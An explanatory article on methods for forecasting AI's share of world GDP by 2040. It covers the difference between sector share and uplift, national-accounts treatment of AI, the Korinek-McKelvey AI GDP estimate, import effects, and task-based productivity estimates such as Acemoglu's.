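# Forecasting AI's Share of World GDP by 2040: Methods, Evidence and Limits

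## What it means to forecast AI's share of world output

Economists, consultancies and international organisations forecast how large a place artificial intelligence (AI) will take in the world economy, often with 2030 or 2040 as the target year. They usually measure this using gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year with nothing counted twice. World GDP is the sum over countries. People use phrases like "AI's share of GDP" for at least three different quantities. The sector share is the part of GDP that comes from the industries that produce AI and the computing it runs on. The GDP uplift is the percentage by which GDP is higher than it would have been without AI, whichever industry the extra output comes from. "Economic value" is a looser term, and may include benefits to consumers that GDP omits.

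A sector share and an uplift are easy to confuse in headlines. McKinsey Global Institute's *The next big arenas of competition* projects that 18 fast-growing industries, including AI software and services, will make up 10 to 16 percent of world GDP by 2040. That is a sector share, and it covers much more than AI. Economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) project that world GDP in 2040 will be about 12 to 13 percent higher than it would be without AI. That is an uplift, and its overlap with McKinsey's range is a coincidence.

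### Value added and revenue

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles America's GDP, starts with an industry's gross output, which for most industries is its sales revenue. It then subtracts intermediate inputs, the goods and services the industry buys and uses up. The remainder is value added, which goes to employees as pay, to governments as taxes on production (less subsidies), and to owners as operating surplus. GDP is the sum of value added across all industries.

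Revenue summed over all industries exceeds GDP because it counts some goods more than once. In BEA's example, a farmer sells eggs to a baker, who sells a birthday cake, and the price of the eggs is included in the sales of both. An industry's revenue divided by GDP is therefore a ratio rather than a share, because these ratios add up to more than 100 percent across the whole economy.

Most statistical offices follow the United Nations' *The System of National Accounts*, which counts equipment that lasts for years as investment, not as a bought-in input. Buying chips therefore does not reduce an AI company's value added, and neither does the chips' depreciation. This is why GDP is called "gross". A draft of the latest edition, which appears in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024), says that value added ought to be net of depreciation, because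 using up capital is a cost of production, but that depreciation can be hard to measure. Since AI chips age in a few years, the industry's gross value added may be well above what it adds after replacing them.

Spending on AI is also not the same as value added, at least in the country that does the spending. In *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that American technology spending kept expanding strongly in the last quarter of 2025, but that its high import content offset the effect on American GDP. The value added in making an imported server counts toward the GDP of the countries that made it.

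### An AI firm and a bank

A small invented economy illustrates the difference between share and uplift. Without AI, it has a bank with revenue of 200 and bought-in inputs of 50, and other firms with total value added of 850, so GDP is 1,000. An AI firm then sells the bank a service for 20 and buys 10 of electricity to run it, which households would otherwise have bought. The bank's staff work the same hours and its prices stay the same, but with the AI it handles 30 percent more business.

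| | Value added without AI | Revenue with AI | Bought-in inputs with AI | Value added with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI firm | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Bank | 150 | 260 | 70 | 190 |
| Other firms | 850 | 850 | 0 | 850 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,130 | 80 | 1,050 |

GDP has risen from 1,000 to 1,050, an uplift of 5 percent. The sector share is 10 divided by 1,050, or just under 1 percent. Using the sector's revenue instead would give 1.9 percent, twice the correct figure. Most of the gain appears in the bank's accounts, so an official table of GDP by industry would record it under banking and show a very small AI sector.

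The price determines how the gain is divided between the AI firm and the bank. Suppose the AI firm has no rivals and can charge 60 instead of 20. Its value added becomes 50, the bank's falls back to 150, and the sector share rises to 4.8 percent. If competition pushes the price down to 12, the share drops to 0.2 percent. The uplift is 5 percent in every case, since the bank does the same extra business whatever it pays. The AI sector can also have a share without any uplift. If an AI firm takes over a contract from a conventional software supplier at the same cost and quality, it gains the value added that the supplier loses.

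So neither figure can substitute for the other, and adding them would count the AI firm's 10 twice, because the uplift of 50 already includes it.

They also differ in whether anyone can check them. Given good enough accounts, statisticians in 2040 will be able to measure the sector share, but not the 1,000, which is the baseline, the path of GDP in a world without the AI effect under study. Forecasters have to construct that baseline. An official growth forecast already includes some effect from AI, so a forecaster who uses one as the baseline and adds a full AI gain counts part of that gain twice. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reported for the Associated Press that IMF economists see the AI boom offsetting part of the damage from higher oil and gas prices, and that their October 2026 forecasts assume the boom in AI demand will moderate.

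### Productivity

Many forecasts of the uplift start from productivity. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* notes that economists typically define labour productivity as GDP per hour worked, so converting a labour productivity forecast into a GDP forecast requires an assumption about hours. In the invented economy, hours did not change, so labour productivity rose by the same 5 percent as GDP. If people had used the gain to work 5 percent fewer hours, GDP would have stayed about the same.

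Output per hour can rise because workers have more capital to work with (capital deepening) or because the same labour and capital produce more (a rise in total factor productivity, or TFP). Economists usually estimate the contribution of capital deepening by multiplying the growth of capital per hour by capital's share of income, and attribute the rest of the growth in output per hour to TFP. If output per hour grows by 5 percent, new data centres raise capital per hour by 6 percent, and capital earns a third of income, then capital deepening accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points and TFP for 3. Some published forecasts report TFP growth and others report labour productivity growth, so a forecast of 3 percent for the first and one of 5 percent for the second may describe the same economy.

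### Value that GDP omits

Suppose the AI firm also gives households a free assistant that they would have to be paid 30 to give up. GDP stays at 1,050 because nobody pays for the assistant. The 30 is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this surplus for the United States. They asked AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answers give a demand curve, and the area under it is the average compensation users would require, which was $124.50 a month in March 2026. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since raised the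 figure to $183 billion for July 2026, with more users but slightly lower valuations per user.

The respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and their answers vary widely. The median user in March would have accepted about $11, so the total depends on a minority who value the tools highly. But 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation ignores any value above that amount, which lowers the estimate. The comparison with revenue is weaker than the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their surplus with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue, a figure from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner.

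Collis and Brynjolfsson presented an earlier version of the estimate, for 2024, in a newspaper article titled *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*. The headline is easy to misread, but in the passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they state that the sum does not appear in GDP. Consumer surplus is a real benefit, and a large one for free products, but it belongs in neither the sector share nor the uplift. Adding it to the uplift also risks some double counting, because nearly half of the users in the March survey used AI for work, and part of its value to them may be output that GDP already includes. For scale, $183 billion is about 0.6 percent of American GDP.

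### Levels and growth rates

Some forecasts give an uplift, which is a change in the level of GDP in a given year. Others give an addition to annual growth. The two are easy to confuse, but adding 1.5 percent to GDP in 2040 is a modest effect, while adding 1.5 percentage points to growth every year until then is a very large one.

Converting one into the other takes a line of algebra. Let baseline growth be b a year, the addition from AI x, the number of years n and the resulting uplift U. Then

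1 + U = ((1 + b + x) / (1 + b))ⁿ

If baseline growth is 2.5 percent a year, an extra half point of annual growth from 2025 to 2040 would leave GDP 7.6 percent above the baseline in 2040. For small effects, multiplying the extra points by the 15 years gives a close approximation. Raising 2040 GDP 5 percent above the baseline would require 0.33 points of extra growth a year, raising it 10 percent would require 0.65, and doubling it would require 4.8.

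The formula spreads the gain evenly, but actual gains may arrive unevenly and may not continue past the end date. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while it spread. Once the market was saturated, output per hour remained permanently higher but grew no faster than before. A forecast of extra growth up to 2040 therefore doesn't imply extra growth after 2040, unless there is reason to think AI will keep generating new gains.

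Dollar amounts are also ambiguous, because they can refer to the extra output of a single year or the total over several years. Third Way, an American think tank, cites projections that AI will add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points to annual US growth for ten years, and equates this with $1.2 trillion to $3.8 trillion of additional growth "per decade". In an economy of about $23.5 trillion, those sums match the extra output of the tenth year alone. The extra output of all ten years together would be roughly $6.6 trillion to $20 trillion. Both are legitimate ways to express the same projection, but confusing them produces an error of about a factor of five.

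### Which dollars

Nominal values use the prices of the year itself, and real values remove the effect of price changes. Official tables often use other names for them. The ONS's *Overview of the Blue Book*, the guide to Britain's national accounts, uses "current prices" and "chained volume measures". The choice between them matters for a forecast that reaches to 2040. In the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output at market exchange rates rises from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to a projected $158.4 trillion in 2031, about 5 percent a year. Real growth in the same projections is only about 2.5 percent a year, so roughly half of the increase reflects changes in prices and exchange rates. An AI sector with value added of $5 trillion in 2031 would be 3.2 percent of that year's GDP, but would appear to be 4.2 percent if divided by 2025 GDP.

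World output in dollars also depends on how currencies such as the rupee and yuan are converted. A dollar changed into rupees at the market exchange rate buys more in India than it does in America. Purchasing power parities (PPPs) correct for this by converting currencies and valuing every country's spending at a single price level, as the World Bank explains in *Purchasing Power Parities and the Size of World Economies*. World output in 2025 was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $210.3 trillion at PPP.

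Almost all of the difference between the two measures comes from poorer countries, since US output is the same in both. According to the IMF, the United States accounted for 14.6 percent of world GDP at PPP in 2025, China for 19.6 percent and India for 8.2 percent. The US share implies an economy of about $31 trillion, which is 26 percent of world GDP at market rates. A wholly US-based AI sector with $1 trillion of value added would be 0.85 percent of world GDP at market rates and 0.48 percent at PPP.

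The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) also affects the uplift from AI. If AI raised American GDP by 10 percent and everyone else's by 2 percent, world GDP would rise by 4.1 percent with market weights and 3.2 percent with PPP weights. Baseline growth differs too. The IMF's headline rate of world growth, which uses PPP weights, was 3.4 percent for 2025, compared with 2.9 percent using market weights. Market rates suit questions about revenue and about who can buy chips on world markets, while PPP suits questions about the volume of goods and services people get. Dividing AI revenue at market rates by world GDP at PPP mixes the two measures and has no good use.

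### The order of decisions

A forecast for 2040 requires the following choices, roughly in this order, because the early ones determine which data the later ones need.

1. Choose the quantity: the sector share, the GDP uplift, or a wider measure of value that includes consumer surplus.
2. Draw the boundary of AI. A sector share needs a list of industries, and it matters a great deal whether chips and data centres are on it. An uplift needs a list of technologies and uses.
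3. Set the baseline, and check how much AI it already contains.
4. For an uplift, estimate how much AI raises productivity where people use it, how fast use spreads, and what happens to hours and investment.
5. For a sector share, project revenue, take off bought-in inputs, and decide what prices AI firms will be able to charge once they have competitors.
6. Combine countries, allowing for trade between them, at market exchange rates or at PPP.
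7. State the result as a level in a given year or as an addition to annual growth, name the year whose prices it uses, and give a range wide enough to cover the doubtful choices made along the way.

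## Deciding which industries count as AI and measuring their size today

Economists have not agreed on which industries make up the AI sector. The narrowest definition includes only companies that train AI models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A wider one adds AI software and services, and McKinsey uses roughly this definition for the AI entry among its 18 industries. Still wider definitions add the cloud companies whose data centres run the models, then the companies that design and make the chips, and then the power companies and builders that supply the data centres. The widest would include every firm that uses AI.

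Suppose a business pays $100 for accounting software with AI features. The software company pays a model developer $40, the developer pays a cloud provider $30, and the cloud provider pays $5 for electricity. If nobody buys any other inputs, value added is $60 for the software company, $10 for the developer, $25 for the cloud provider and $5 for the power company. The AI sector's value added from this purchase is $10 if the sector includes only developers, $70 if it also includes software companies, $95 if cloud providers are added and $100 if power companies are too. Adding up the four companies' revenues instead would give $175.

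Cloud providers buy chips as an investment, so the chipmaker's value added falls outside this chain and comes on top of the $100. It depends on how much new capacity cloud providers install that year, not on how much AI people use. A sector that includes chips will look large during a building boom and can shrink when building slows, even if use keeps growing.

Training a model is an investment too. A developer that rents $80 of computing to train a model and sells only $50 of services would seem to have negative value added. Statisticians avoid this by treating research and development as investment, so the new model counts as part of the developer's output in the year it is made. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that even under the narrowest boundary, firms producing AI models account for "a noticeable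 fraction" of the US software industry's gross output.

### Hard cases

The table applies each boundary to a search engine that shows AI-written answers, a bank that builds its own model, and a chip that one country exports to another. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Boundary | Search engine with AI answers | Bank's in-house model | Exported chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | The model, if the company trains its own | Out | Out |
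| AI software and services | Some part of the advertising business | In, usually valued at cost | Out |
| Cloud and data centres | The computing behind the answers | Any rented computing | Its services, where the data centre stands |
| Chips | Chips for new capacity | Chips for new capacity | In, for the exporting country |
| Power and construction | Electricity and buildings | Electricity and buildings | Electricity and buildings |
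| All users of AI | The whole company | The whole bank | Every firm that uses its services |

The search engine's AI revenue is hard to measure because users don't pay for the answers. The company earns its money from advertisers and doesn't bill separately for the advertising that AI answers attract. Allocating the revenue by computing cost would give a very different result from allocating it by number of searches. Cloud companies pose a similar problem. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga note in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65 percent of the world cloud market but publish no formal split between AI and conventional services. They think conventional services probably still bring in most of the revenue, so counting the whole cloud industry as AI would be a serious overestimate.

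The bank's model has no sale price either, but national accountants have a rule for software that a company develops for its own use. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a BEA working paper, gives the example of a telecommunications company that develops an AI customer service application for itself. BEA records the research, worth $50, and the finished software, worth another $50, as investment, which raises the company's value added by $100. An AI account organised by product could include that $100 if someone could estimate it, but a list of AI companies would miss it because the telecommunications company doesn't sell AI.

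A chip made in Arizona for a French data centre adds to American GDP when the factory sells it, and the services it runs add to French GDP afterwards. For a world total this causes no trouble, as long as both countries record their part. (With chips that American companies design but have made in Asia, they don't.)

The AI sector should not include every business that uses AI. Just over 21 percent of American businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a July 2026 BEA paper. Counting all their output would put bakeries and hospitals in the AI sector because their staff draft emails with a chatbot. AI's effect on its users' output should be counted in the GDP uplift.

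### Why official tables scatter AI

Industry classifications group businesses by their main activity, but businesses in many industries produce AI. The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which American statistical agencies use, puts AI research with research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, and robot programming with custom computer programming. AI chips fall under semiconductors, and a chatbot subscription may fall under software publishing or data processing. Each of these categories also includes much that is unrelated to AI.

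BEA's supply and use tables are more detailed. The supply table shows which industries make each product, and the use table shows who buys it. Highfill and colleagues point out that the tables have no product category that is only AI, even though they distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking.

Two more of their examples show what the tables leave out. In one, a telecommunications company pays a software designer $100 for an AI customer service application, and the designer buys $20 of inputs. The tables show $80 of value added in computer systems design, $20 in the supplying industries and $100 of investment in software, but they don't show that the software is AI. In the other, a software designer pays $25 to license an AI code generator for three months and sells the resulting program for $100. The AI provider's value added is $25 and the designer's is $75.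 The $25 is part of GDP and the AI sector, but it does not appear separately in final spending because the price of the finished program includes it. Any gain from time the designer saved is in the designer's surplus and can't be separated from other profit.

### Three steps to a satellite account

National accountants measure activities spread across industries by building satellite accounts. BEA has them for outdoor recreation, tourism, the marine economy and the digital economy. Because these accounts use the same data and methods as GDP, their totals can be expressed as shares of GDP. In 2022 the marine economy was 1.8 percent of GDP and the digital economy was 10.0 percent. These shares can't always be added together, because the accounts may overlap. AI software, for example, would be counted in both an AI account and the digital economy account.

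BEA builds most of these accounts in three steps.

1. It chooses the relevant product categories in the supply and use tables.
2. Where a category contains other things as well, it estimates the relevant share.
3. It uses the tables to work out which industries make those products, and from that their output, value added, employment and pay.

Which industries count as AI depends on the definition, and the available definitions are broad. The US Census Bureau's includes data analytics and "decision making systems", which could cover a lot of ordinary business software. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Highfill and colleagues look for common ground among such definitions and propose starting with chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data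 services, and research and development.

The second step is the hard one. American trade statistics have dozens of semiconductor categories, but they mix AI chips with other chips. Company filings report revenue but often don't separate American from foreign production. Counts of data scientists and database architects could set an upper limit on AI work within the software industry, but those people do other work too. A National Science Foundation survey that covered AI research in 2019 found 2,590 companies doing some, but it has not covered the topic consistently since. Private market research firms sell estimates of AI revenue, and BEA, which has used such data before for cloud services, may have little choice but to use them for AI.

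In the third step, accountants often assume that the AI part of an industry has the same ratio of value added to output as the rest. If computer services have output of $500 billion and value added of $300 billion, and AI makes up a tenth of the output, they would estimate AI value added at $30 billion. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because a company that rents a lot of computing has less value added per dollar of sales than a consultancy that mostly pays staff.

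### What BEA has published

The 2025 paper does not estimate the AI sector's size or growth. In an April 2026 summary, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, the same economists (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) still describe data availability as perhaps a larger obstacle than definitions. They warn that new government surveys would take many years to produce usable data.

BEA's other 2026 papers are about industries that use AI. According to New Space Economy (2026), Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels tested in February whether industries' AI intensity is associated with changes in productivity, labour, capital and purchased inputs. In April they extended the work to costs and prices. The July paper compared the AI use that businesses expected with what they reported six months later. These papers are relevant to the uplift and to adoption, but they don't measure the AI sector's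 share of GDP.

Arora (2026), BEA's director, announced in June that the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. His description of AI production includes data centre construction and energy use as well as algorithm development. That is wider than the 2025 proposal, which said only that one could argue for including data centre construction. In late November, BEA still listed the release as planned for 2026. The agency has used "super intelligence" in place of "AI" since an executive order of September 29, so the figures will describe the "SI economy".

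### How Korinek and McKelvey reach $250 billion

The most complete estimate so far comes from outside the agency, in a Bank of Canada staff paper by Korinek and McKelvey (2026). *Measuring the AI Economy* puts America's "AI GDP" at $250.7 billion in 2025, about 0.8 percent of American GDP.

One way to define AI GDP is to imagine that every AI data centre and research lab stands on an island. The island imports electricity, labour and chips from the human economy and exports AI services to it. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it imports. Installing a chip adds the same amount to the island's investment and its imports, so spending on chips and data centre construction cancels out. The measure therefore excludes the profits of chip designers such as Nvidia.

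Almost no AI company publishes the numbers needed to measure the industry's size, so Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity. They use projections of American AI data centres' power use, along with data on which chips are installed and how much power each draws, to work out how many hours the chips ran. They then multiply the hours by the rental price of each type of chip. This values the computing at $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. As a check, they make a second estimate from worldwide chip sales, which is consistent with the first once they adjust for the wider coverage.

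Next they assume that half of the computing trains models and supports research, and the other half serves users (inference). They value training at the cost of its computing and count it as investment in "model capital". They value services to users at 1.5 times the cost of the computing, and the markup covers the return on the models and the software around them.

| Component, 2025 | $ billion |
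|---|---|
| Training computing | 109.6 |
| AI services revenue | 164.4 |
| Less data centre labour | 0.4 |
| Less electricity | 11.9 |
| Less AI services labour | 11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The "revenue" in the table is a modelled value, not a total of recorded sales. It includes free chatbot use, which has a computing cost but no price. This method can therefore count the search engine's AI answers, but it values them as though someone paid for them at a markup.

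It helps to write the calculation as a formula. Let C be the value of computing in billions of dollars and s the share of it that serves users. Training contributes (1 − s)C. Services contribute 1.5sC, less a tenth of sC for the labour that runs them. Electricity and data centre labour together take off 12.3. So for 2025

AI GDP = C(1 + 0.4s) − 12.3

With C at 219.2 and s at one half, this gives 250.7. The split between training and services, which Korinek and McKelvey describe as largely unobserved, has little effect on the result. Raising s to 70 percent gives 268, and lowering it to 30 percent gives 233. The rental price matters more. If chips rented for 20 percent less than assumed, AI GDP would be about 198. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract rate for each type of chip and hold it constant over time, so an error in those rates would carry over almost fully to the estimate.

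AI GDP also differs from the AI sector's value added, which includes wages, because the island treats labour as an import and subtracts it. Adding back the two labour items would raise the total to about $262 billion. The salaries of AI researchers are also missing, because training is counted only at the cost of computing, whereas ordinary accounts would include the researchers' pay in the cost of the model. A large part of the rental value, however, only covers the cost of chips wearing out. A forecaster can use $250 billion as a rough starting value for data centres and AI services in the United States, excluding chipmaking and most staff pay.

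### Growth above 2,000 percent a year

In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Korinek and McKelvey also estimate how much AI the money bought, and by that measure growth was far higher.

For services, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They sort the models into tiers by benchmark performance and follow the price per token of the cheapest model in each tier. A token is a unit of text about the length of a word or less. The price per token at a given level of performance fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. Models' responses also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only 16 times as much AI output (35 divided by 2.2), equivalent to a price fall of 94 percent. Spending on computing for services grew 2.4-fold, so the quality-adjusted output of services grew about 39-fold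 in a year (2.4 times 16), or by roughly 3,800 percent.

Training output grew about ninefold because the physical amount of computing tripled and better algorithms made each unit nearly three times as effective. Weighting services and training equally gives growth in AI production of 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025. The actual split is unobserved, and it affects the result here. If only 30 percent of the spending had gone on services, the 2025 figure would be about 1,700 percent. Real AI GDP grew a little faster than production, by more than 2,600 percent in 2025, because the island's use of electricity and labour grew much more slowly than its output.

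These figures mean that a buyer in 2025 could get the same capabilities a given model had in 2024 for about a sixteenth of the price. American statistical agencies make similar adjustments for computers, and Korinek and McKelvey note that even price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year are considered outliers there.

But a 39-fold increase in output does not make AI 39 times as useful. The adjustment treats benchmark performance as what people buy, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark performance and economic value is uncertain. People also use cheap tokens for things they would never have paid the old price for. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI GDP in 2025 was $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, about the size of the American economy, but people would not have bought anything close to that quantity at those prices.

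Estimates of growth in the whole economy depend heavily on which year's prices are used. At 2023 prices, the AI output added in 2024 was worth about $1.1 trillion, or 4 percent of American GDP, but at 2024 prices it was worth about $99 billion, or 0.3 percent. Statisticians normally use a Fisher index, which averages growth at the old and new prices, and here that average is about 2 percent. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality adjustment could add at most 2 percentage points to real American growth for 2024 and 4 for 2025.

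The true addition is probably far smaller, because businesses buy much of this output as an input. If statisticians decide that a bank received 16 times as much AI for its money, they raise the AI company's real output and the bank's real inputs by the same amount. Real value added moves from the bank to the AI company, and total real GDP doesn't change. Only AI that consumers buy, that firms count as investment or that foreigners import can raise measured real GDP directly.

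A sector's share of GDP should be measured in current dollars. Chips are a useful precedent. Their quality-adjusted output grew enormously for decades, but their share of American GDP stayed modest and fairly stable because prices fell nearly as fast as output grew.

### Why imported hardware adds so little to GDP

Spending on data centres has grown rapidly. Carpinelli and colleagues report that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Much of that equipment is imported, so this spending is an imperfect measure of the AI sector's size.

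GDP is consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports, minus imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so GDP rises by $30 million. Imports are subtracted to remove foreign production already included in the investment figure, not because they shrink the economy.

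*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, estimates how much AI investment contributes to American growth. Because the national accounts have no line for AI, the note combines investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, and adjusts for trade. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), this spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025, or 0.14 points after subtracting 0.61 for net imports. In the first quarter of 2026 it contributed 0.73 points, in an economy growing at 2.1 percent. Axios' wording implies that the 0.73 already subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts.

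A contribution that rises from 0.14 to 0.73 points in one quarter is a poor basis for a trend. Timing may explain some of the swing, since companies import equipment in bursts. The categories are also too broad, because computer equipment includes ordinary office machines and software includes much that isn't AI. Soto and colleagues call their assumptions strong and offer the series as a proxy.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how different the economy would be without the building boom. In the model, the boom alone has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, an effect kept small mainly by imports. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. The model also includes higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment. Furman left out any gains in productivity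 and stresses that the estimates come from a single model.

Finished data centres will matter more for the AI sector's share of GDP than their construction does. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, at current prices and rates of use, the services of new American data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. Those services are mostly domestic value added, even when the chips were imported from Taiwan.

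### A chip design that no country counts

Epoch AI, a research group, argues in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) that imports explain less than they seem to because some of their value is American. Its main example is Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Nvidia then sells the chips abroad to companies that assemble servers, and American data centres import the servers.

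Suppose Nvidia pays TSMC $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to an assembler, which sells it to an American data centre for $50,000 as part of a server. American investment and imports each rise by $50,000. Nvidia's $30,000 margin should count as an American export, but it isn't recorded as one because the chip never crossed the American border on its way to the assembler and TSMC never paid for the design. The recorded contribution to GDP is therefore zero instead of $30,000.

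Epoch AI estimates that this has lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. It uses the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in for the missing value, and acknowledges that the estimate could be too high or too low. BEA confirmed that it lacks data on such sales. Under international guidelines revised in 2025, they should be counted as exports of goods, but BEA took five years to implement the previous revision. Goldman Sachs had earlier found a gap using another method. It estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, of which measured GDP included $45 billion (Fortune, 2025).

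Taiwan's accounts follow the guidelines and correctly leave out Nvidia's margin. TSMC's manufacturing therefore counts in Taiwan, but the value of the chip design counts nowhere and is missing from world GDP. Epoch AI estimates the gap for semiconductors at about $140 billion a year, which is only 0.12 percent of world GDP but more than half of Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP. A forecaster who includes chips in the AI sector should add the missing amount to both the sector and GDP. The American accounts do record the missing value in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes and in theory equals GDP.

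### How other countries define the sector

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) counts more than 5,800 AI companies, with combined revenue of £23.9 billion and gross value added of £11.8 billion. The value added is about 0.4 percent of British GDP, or 49 pence for each pound of the companies' revenue.

The study starts with companies, whereas BEA starts with products. For the first edition, the UK government's researchers used business databases and software that reads company websites to list 3,421 possible AI firms, then filtered the list using 217 keywords and categories. The UK government classed 60 percent of the remaining 3,170 firms as dedicated AI businesses and 40 percent as diversified, with AI as one part of a broader business. The sector's measured size depends on how much of a diversified firm's revenue counts as AI. The method can also record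 changes in marketing as growth. The number of companies grew by 85 percent in two years, and some of the newcomers may have started describing existing products as AI.

The American figure of 0.8 percent and the British figure of 0.4 percent cover different things, so they don't show that AI is twice as important in America as in Britain. The American figure includes in-house and free AI but leaves out most pay. The British figure includes the pay of AI companies' staff but would miss a model that a bank built for its own use.

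Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) plans an account closer to BEA's. In *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, the ONS has chosen several AI-related product categories but has not yet published totals. It lists residency and economic ownership among its difficulties, which in practice means deciding how much of an American company's AI business in London to count as British. When the account appears, Britain will have two official measures of its AI sector, which will probably differ.

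The AI plan that China's State Council issued in 2017 aims for a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and more than 10 trillion yuan including related industries. The tenfold difference comes entirely from which industries are counted. Both targets are for industry scale, which is closer to sales than to value added.

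## Estimating productivity gains from the tasks AI can do

Most forecasts of how much AI will raise GDP start from individual tasks. AI can speed up a home inspector's report writing, for example, but not the drive to each house. Economists estimate what AI saves on each task and add up the savings across the economy. They use nearly the same formula, but their estimates of the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over the next ten years range from less than 1 percent to about 20 percent.

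### The method

1. List the tasks that make up each job. American researchers mostly use O\*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do.
2. Score each task for exposure, meaning whether AI could do it or speed it up substantially.
3. Keep the exposed tasks that are worth automating, since using AI also has costs.
4. Estimate how much AI cuts the cost of those tasks, usually from experiments that compare workers with and without it.
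5. Weight each task by its share of GDP. Wages usually stand in for this.
6. Add up the weighted savings.

The last step relies on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. If firms spend 2 percent of GDP on bookkeeping and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the same bookkeeping takes fewer resources, saving 0.2 percent of GDP. The economy can use those resources for something else, so TFP rises by 0.2 percent. Firms will also rearrange their work, but for a small change this adds almost nothing, because they had already chosen the cheapest arrangement they could find. The theorem also requires prices to reflect costs, which they don't where a few firms dominate a market.

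For n tasks, the formula is

g = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where g is the proportional rise in TFP, w is a task's share of GDP and c is the proportion by which AI cuts its cost. Nobody has reliable figures for thousands of separate tasks, so most forecasters multiply averages instead:

g = E × F × S × L

E is the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks, and F is the fraction of them worth automating. S is the average saving in labour costs where people use AI, and L is labour's share of the cost of those tasks. Multiplying these averages gives too low an estimate if AI saves the most on the tasks that make up most of GDP.

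### How Acemoglu gets less than 1 percent

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI will raise American TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. His value for E is 19.9 percent, from exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues first published in 2023. For F he uses 23 percent, a figure that Svanberg and colleagues calculated for computer vision. At the costs of the time, American firms would have gained from using AI in only that share of the vision tasks it could do. S is 27 percent, the average of two early experiments, one with customer service agents and one with people doing professional writing. With L at 0.57,

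g = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

This means tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP become about 15 percent cheaper. The result, 0.70 percent, is slightly above Acemoglu's published maximum. The first three inputs give that maximum if L is about 0.53.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones. Allowing for that lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent.

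A forecaster would have to raise at least two inputs together to get a much larger result. With the other inputs unchanged, setting E to 100 percent gives 3.5 percent, making every exposed task worth automating gives 3.1 percent, and assuming AI does the labour for free gives 2.6 percent.

### Scoring exposure

Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) illustrates how much depends on exposure scores. The analysis, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same scores as Acemoglu but gets an exposed share of 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's.

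Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could complete at high quality. The two forecasters weight the categories differently.

| Part of the task AI could do | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

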